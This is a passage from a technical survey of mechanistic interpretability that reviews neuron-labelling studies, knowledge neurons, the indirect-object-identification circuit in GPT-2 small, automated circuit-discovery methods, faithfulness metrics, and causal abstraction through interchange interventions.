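They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a neuron carries the year, then copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, swapping whole groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer,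 the 20 per cent of neurons that tracked those words best, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. They found no task where swapping a single neuron was enough.

This tests more than the description claims. A neuron might detect years but pass the information to some other computation, or it might be one of many neurons that detect them. So the result shows that these labels are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but it doesn't show that every label is false.

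Vague labels are another problem. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" should fire on "olives", so it's hard to say what would count as a mistake.

### One unit, several datasets

A neuron's label can also depend on which text the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

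Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a unit most strongly or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets chosen by activation, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four datasets, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The explanation is partly geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and sentences with nearby vectors tend to be alike, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction often share a theme. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the theme changes with the dataset. Consistent with this, annotators found patterns just as often (82 per cent) when Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions instead of units.

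These "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT outputs for a sentence, not MLP neurons. Such coordinates aren't special directions, so it's not surprising that random directions did just as well. The study is therefore weak evidence against labelling MLP neurons. Its advice to test a label on several datasets still applies to MLP neurons, because their labels also come from the examples that activate them most strongly in some body of text.

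### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron, they gradually raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{a}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

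$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{a})}{\partial a}\, d\gamma$$

For each wording of a fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept those selected for most of the wordings. This left about four neurons per fact, out of the 36,864 in the model. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

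Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for being highly active had almost no effect. These percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and "Dublin" might well remain the model's first choice.

The first result, that removing the neurons lowers the probability of the answer, is less informative than it looks, because Dai and colleagues had in effect selected the neurons for this. The integral they used equals $P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero. Their test on text collected from the web gives better evidence. The neurons were much more active on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact than on sentences that mentioned only the first (0.485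 against 0.019). For example, the neurons for Dublin responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", and only weakly to a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where replacing "those" with "that" would be wrong. In BERT, one neuron mattered for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Suppressing them changed the probabilities of words that express number, but few people would say these neurons store a fact about the world.

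This shows that the search finds neurons that promote a particular word, whatever the reason. It doesn't by itself refute the idea of knowledge neurons, since MLP blocks could store facts and grammatical patterns in the same way.

Niu and colleagues also argue that changing a stored fact should change whatever follows from it. If an edit makes a model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. If an edit changes what a model says about who treats toothache, it should also change what the model says about who treats "tooth pain". ROME, a related method that edits MLP weights, failed both tests. Earlier work found that edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90 per cent of the time, but to consequences only about 50 per cent of the time. For example, a model edited to say that someone studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College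 should also say that they studied in Boston, not Dublin. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

A model could fail the reversal test and still have stored an association, because it might store "Canada to Ottawa" and "Ottawa to Canada" separately. But most people mean more by knowing a fact than having a one-way association between words.

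A neuron can also change the answer without storing the fact. Earlier layers might retrieve "Dublin", and the neuron might only strengthen that answer just before the output. This is plausible for most of the neurons Dai and colleagues found, because they are in the top layers. To show that certain neurons store the fact, a researcher would have to show that their input identifies Ireland and the question about its capital but not yet Dublin, and that their output adds Dublin to the residual stream.

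### What a neuron detects and what it writes

By 2023, many researchers had stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as "not … a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned instead to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders.

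Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. Their work concerns recent models, which mostly use gated neurons. The activation of a gated neuron is a product of two factors:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}})$$

SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream in some contexts and may subtract it in quite different ones.

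Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on the OpenAI labelling project, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which suggest that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The OpenAI project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used a different model, tools and criteria. A neuron with one job at each pole may also still have two jobs in total.

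Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function expands during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one function depends on whether we want the label to explain the neuron's responses or predict them. The shared history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted that it would fire on "do it yourself". Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what we count as one thing and how many weak activations we include, and offers them only as a rough guide.

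The essay divided researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had helped to test the GPT-2 XL descriptions, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. The paper grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

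They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. From a description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is easier than telling "Wednesday" from "Thursday". In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, which is direct evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the model uses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how far such results extend beyond the prompts tested, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations.

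Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when the same rise in loss was allowed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3 model, against 37.9 per cent in the smallest) but about twenty times as many in total. Even if each neuron is readable, a single prediction by a large model may involve too many neurons for a person to follow.

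Anthropic has also returned to neurons, with more attention to what they write. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Multiplying an output vector directly by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ ignores what later layers do with it. The J-lens first multiplies it by the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final residual stream:

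$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w^{\text{out}}$$

The average runs over prompts and over positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$. The largest entries of the readout correspond to the tokens the neuron tends to promote.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic, even though it does the same thing in both cases. Its automated description doesn't mention John.

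A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can still have a single effect, so a label based only on its triggers may miss what it contributes. The 1 per cent figure depends on the J-lens, which describes contributions in single tokens. As Barez and colleagues point out, many concepts take more than one token to express, and the readouts are noisy in early layers.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits poorly with the idea that a fact depends on a handful of knowledge neurons. The neurons involved did, however, generally represent concepts related to the fact. Neuron labels also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by what they detect and write were generally better than keyword search at finding harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled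 examples.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are meaningful units, we should be able to build small circuits from them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

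Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those coordinates were about a hundred times larger. The method for estimating each neuron's effect also improved. The older method averages gradients over several steps, while the new one needs a single pass through a version of the model with its non-linear operations held fixed.

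Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test the labels, they multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Every group except "state" changed the model's answer in a way that fitted its label. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

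Scaling the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Huang and colleagues had looked for single-neuron effects of this kind in GPT-2 XL and not found them, but they used a different intervention. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, which tests whether the neuron carries a particular answer, whereas scaling tests whether it promotes capitals in general.

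The experiment is better evidence for the roles of these groups than for a complete account of how the model finds the answer. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and left out 234 others that the method also rated as important. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and researchers need better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

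## Finding a circuit and testing it

The most studied circuit in any language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and researchers have since used it to test most methods of finding and checking circuits.

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name, and the logit difference averaged 3.56 across all the sentences. The right name's probability averaged 49 per cent, since other words can also come next.

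A model could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### The heads, from input to output

1. Three *duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write information about where it is.
2. Four *induction heads* do the same job by another route. With the help of two previous-token heads, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first one. Later heads use their output not to predict "went" but as a sign that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to the first "John".
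3. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy the information there to the last position. This changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
4. Three *name mover heads* attend from "to" to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
5. Two *negative name mover heads* also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. One of them is head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppressing head.
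6. Eight *backup name mover heads* matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order, starting from the output. At each stage they asked which heads directly affect the part of the circuit they had already found, and they introduced path patching to answer this. To test whether a head $h$ directly affects the name movers' queries, for example, they:

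1. ran the model on the original sentence and saved every head's output;
2. did the same for a sentence with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated;
3. ran the original sentence again with $h$'s output from the three-name sentence and every other head's output held at its original value, and saved the queries that the name movers would now form;
4. ran the original sentence once more, replaced only those queries, and let everything after them respond.

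The drop in logit difference in the last run measures how much $h$ matters through this one path. The MLP blocks are not frozen in the third run, so a "direct" path can still pass through them.

Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head directly to the logits. This greatly reduced the logit difference for three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, and greatly increased it for two other heads, the negative name movers. They found the S-inhibition heads by patching paths to the name movers' queries. Patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching paths to the induction heads' keys revealed the previous-token heads.

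Path patching shows only which heads affect which, so each label needed separate evidence. That evidence is good for the name movers, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of names through each name mover's OV circuit, the same name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

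For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues tested what information the heads pass on. The name movers could be avoiding the *word* "John" or the *place* where "John" first appears. To separate the two, they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated word the same. The average logit differences were:

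| Word signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". If $p$ and $w$ are the position and word signals, each set to 1 for original, −1 for reversed and 0 for unrelated, the logit difference is about $2.31p + 0.99w$, so the position matters more than twice as much as the word. Lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), which suggests that the heads pass on the distance between the two "John"s rather than an absolute position.

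The evidence is weaker for the heads that supply the position signal. Wang and colleagues showed that these heads' outputs carry the signal and that the heads have the expected attention patterns on random tokens. They didn't check the duplicate-token heads' weights to see whether the QK circuit matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies positions, and they didn't work out how induction heads produce a pointer.

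They discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because of self-repair. They then repeated the path patching and kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2 per cent and did not belong to another class. They call this cut-off arbitrary. Only four of the eight heads closely resemble name movers, and one of the others mostly copies "John".

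The account largely omits the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how heads move information in a model whose MLP blocks all keep running.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences built from the same template. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. This mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to explain only the choice of name.

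Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model $M$. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the task. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that omits $C_2$ would wrongly predict that the model fails without $C_1$. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay close when we remove the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of $C$,

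$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If we take $K = C_1$, nothing is left of the proposed circuit while the model still does the task, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The resulting subsets mixed heads from several classes, and one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

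The third criterion, minimality, rules out unnecessary parts. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Choosing $K$ separately for each head makes the test fair to heads whose work others duplicate. For example, the circuit scored 0.24 without any of the S-inhibition heads and 1.01 when head 10 in layer 8 was put back, so this head alone was worth 0.77. Every head passed if we accept 1 per cent of the original logit difference as enough, which is lenient. Two of the backups raised the score only from 0.41 to 0.45.

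Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that had no backup or negative heads. The crude circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it did much worse on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads. In the search for the worst subset, both circuits did about equally badly.

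### Searching automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It works on edges, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,000. Starting from the whole graph, ACDC goes from the output back to the input and tries removing each edge in turn, by replacing what passes along it with its value on a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is what remains of the graph and $D$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the subgraph's, ACDC removes edge $e$ for good if

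$$D(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how much extra error we accept per edge, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers had already found by hand all 68 edges that ACDC kept, and these edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

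On the name task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers. A search meant to preserve the logit difference can miss them because removing heads that lower it counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very low thresholds. The order in which edges are tested can also affect the result. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the behavior, a greedy search removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other.

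ACDC also needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge whose value is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, it estimates the effect on a metric $L$ as

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge in the model. Researchers call this version edge attribution patching, or EAP.

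The estimate assumes that the metric changes in a straight line between the two values, which is often false in attention. For example, a position with a score of 6 gets 0.98 of the attention if nine other positions score 0. If the corrupted prompt lowers its score to 0, its attention falls to 0.10, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax is nearly flat at a score of 6, so the gradient there gives an estimated drop of only 0.13, which could make an important connection look unimportant.

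EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) deals with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted state. In the example, averaging over the midpoints of five equal steps from 6 to 0 predicts the correct drop of 0.88. One variant interpolates between the two prompts' input vectors, and another interpolates between their internal activations.

A third approach trains a mask over the edges, much as causal head gating trains a gate for each head. Edge Pruning replaces the values on removed edges with patched ones, while DiscoGP sets them to zero to find stand-alone circuits.

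MIB, a 2025 benchmark, compares many of these methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variant of EAP-IG that moves between input vectors does best on average, though other attribution methods are competitive. MIB rewards circuits that keep the model's performance with as few parts as possible, so its ranking is a good guide to which method finds small, faithful circuits. But a method can rank highly without showing what the parts do.

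### How much the faithfulness score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the name circuit under different choices:

- Removing edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With edges removed at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median was well over 100 per cent.
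- Using outputs from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, as did ablating at every token position.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name sentences raised the score.
- The circuit scored higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

Some combinations scored below 0, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Scores over 100 per cent are also a problem, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

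The score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average about 138. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is less sensitive to prompts where the model's own preference is weak but lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average.

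They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Average activations preserve the information that a name comes next, while zeros remove it, so a circuit tested with zeros must also include whatever makes the model output a name. They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same on every input, so replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, breaks the program. Earlier tests counted this edge as part of the true circuit and penalized search methods for missing it, even though those methods used values from other inputs and so could not detect it. When the same kind of ablation was used to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

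Much of the variation, then, comes from asking slightly different questions, and we can deal with it by stating which question we are asking. This doesn't explain the spread between prompts or the scores far above 100 per cent, because those appear even when the method is fixed.

The result also depends on whether the test keeps only the circuit's edges or every edge that leaves its components. Keeping every edge includes connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits for copying sequences by up to 85 percentage points.

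### Hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a standard for what is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
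- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit from a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three.

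Oddly, a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail the equivalence test, while one that was often far too high and equally often far too low would pass. Failing the minimality test is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier result that every head in the name circuit matters, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whether a head matters after some other heads have been removed, and a duplicated head can pass that test. Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise complete circuit, so a duplicated connection will seem useless.

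They also ran easier tests comparing the name circuit with random circuits, and it passed. It was more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent as many edges as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. So the circuit is far from an arbitrary set of edges, even though it isn't the exact and complete circuit.

A result from Shi and colleagues makes removal tests harder to trust. When they replaced the removed parts with values from corrupted prompts, removing the *entire model* did less damage than removing only the name circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. A possible explanation is that a model running entirely on the corrupted prompt has no preference between the two names, but mixing values from both prompts makes it prefer the wrong one.

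### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

A circuit with a good average score can also fail completely on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired 1,000 sentences with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. For the name circuit, the average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. The worst sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

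They noticed that many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this explanation, but the other four involve a basketball, and the same few sentences recur in the list. The Greater-Than circuit was much more reliable. Its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

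These tests were stricter than the original ones in two ways. First, KL divergence counts every difference in the predictions, while the logit difference measures only how strongly the circuit prefers "Tiffany" to "Sean". A circuit that predicts "them" may still have that preference. Second, the corrupted sentences had different places and objects. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that no head in the proposed mechanism depends on the place or the object. When they matched the places and objects, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the worst cases, the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or a name from the corrupted sentence, so it failed at the task itself.

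### Whether the search finds the same circuit twice

If a search method discovers *the* circuit for a task, it should find much the same one from a slightly different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this by resampling the prompts 100 times and running EAP-IG on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either:

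$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The index averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. Paraphrasing the prompts, or generating new ones of the same kind, gave an index of about 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest this value as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under resampling.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when measured exactly, without gradients, an edge's effect in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Under EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A search that averages these effects and applies a cut-off will keep or drop borderline edges more or less by chance.

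Changing the settings made a bigger difference. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that agreed with the model on 81 and 80 per cent of prompts but had only three edges in common. Overlaps for the name task in the same model were as low as 0.071. This is weaker evidence, because all of those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and we wouldn't expect such poor circuits to overlap.

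Some of the variation may also arise because the model handles some templates differently from others. In that case, a circuit averaged over all of them describes a mixture that might not operate on any single sentence. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task and found that the circuits fall into families. More data or better estimates wouldn't remove this kind of variation, but a researcher could remove it by studying each family separately. Neither explanation accounts for the several nearly disjoint circuits that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found for this task by deliberately searching for them.

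### From a faithful circuit to the functions of its parts

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are calculated from a list of heads, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head" would not change any score. A circuit could therefore score perfectly on all three tests even if every claim about what its parts do was wrong. This is more obvious with automated searches, which return only the list. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves the interpretation of the parts to the researcher.

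The scores also don't determine how the circuit does the task. The same heads could avoid the word "John" or avoid its position, and $F(C)$ would be 3.10 either way. The experiment with reversed signals showed that the model does both. That experiment involved replacing an internal state and predicting the new answer, which is the basic idea of causal abstraction, a more general way to test a proposed algorithm.

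The stated roles can be used to predict the model's behaviour on new sentences, and Wang and colleagues tested one such prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the increase wasn't caused just by adding a sentence.

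This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The model also still answered correctly more than three-quarters of the time. The simple procedure doesn't explain this, since it would discard both names and have nothing left to output. In these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which does not occur in the sentences used to find the circuit.

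## Testing whether the model runs a stated algorithm

To test what the parts of a circuit do, not just which parts belong to it, researchers first write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables. They then look for places in the network that behave as those variables should.

### Swapping in a value from another run

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher:

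1. runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the state at $L$;
2. runs it on 1 + 2 + 3, where the answer is 6;
3. repeats the second run with the saved state at $L$, and lets everything after it respond.

If $L$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact new answer. 12 is the wrong answer to both sums, so a patch that only damaged the network would be unlikely to produce it.

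An answer of 12 still doesn't show *which* two numbers the network added. Each number in 4 + 5 + 6 is 3 larger than its counterpart in 1 + 2 + 3, so swapping any partial sum of two numbers would give 12. Taking the state from 5 + 4 + 9 instead separates the hypotheses:

| What $L$ holds | Answer with the state from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with the state from 5 + 4 + 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First + second | 12 | 12 |
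| First + third | 12 | 16 |
| Second + third | 12 | 14 |
| All three added | 15 | 18 |
| First number only | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these rival sums layer by layer in GPT-2 small.

Even the second test can't rule out that $L$ stores the first two numbers separately and hasn't added them. A researcher could check by replacing only part of the state. If the numbers are separate, replacing some part should change only the first number and give 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

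### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can assign a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm, so that setting the variable has the same effect as setting its neurons in the network. Some neurons may be left unassigned.

One example is hierarchical equality, a task where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "true". If the model runs this algorithm, then replacing its state for the second comparison with the state from an input where that pair didn't match should change the answer to "false".

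Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\left[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on input $b$ when its state at $L$ is replaced with the state from input $s$. Similarly, $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on $b$ when its variable $V$ is given the value it has on $s$. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

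In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several quantifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". A classifier based on BERT got 88 per cent of the hardest examples right, and it partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler recurrent network got 46 per cent right and showed no such match.

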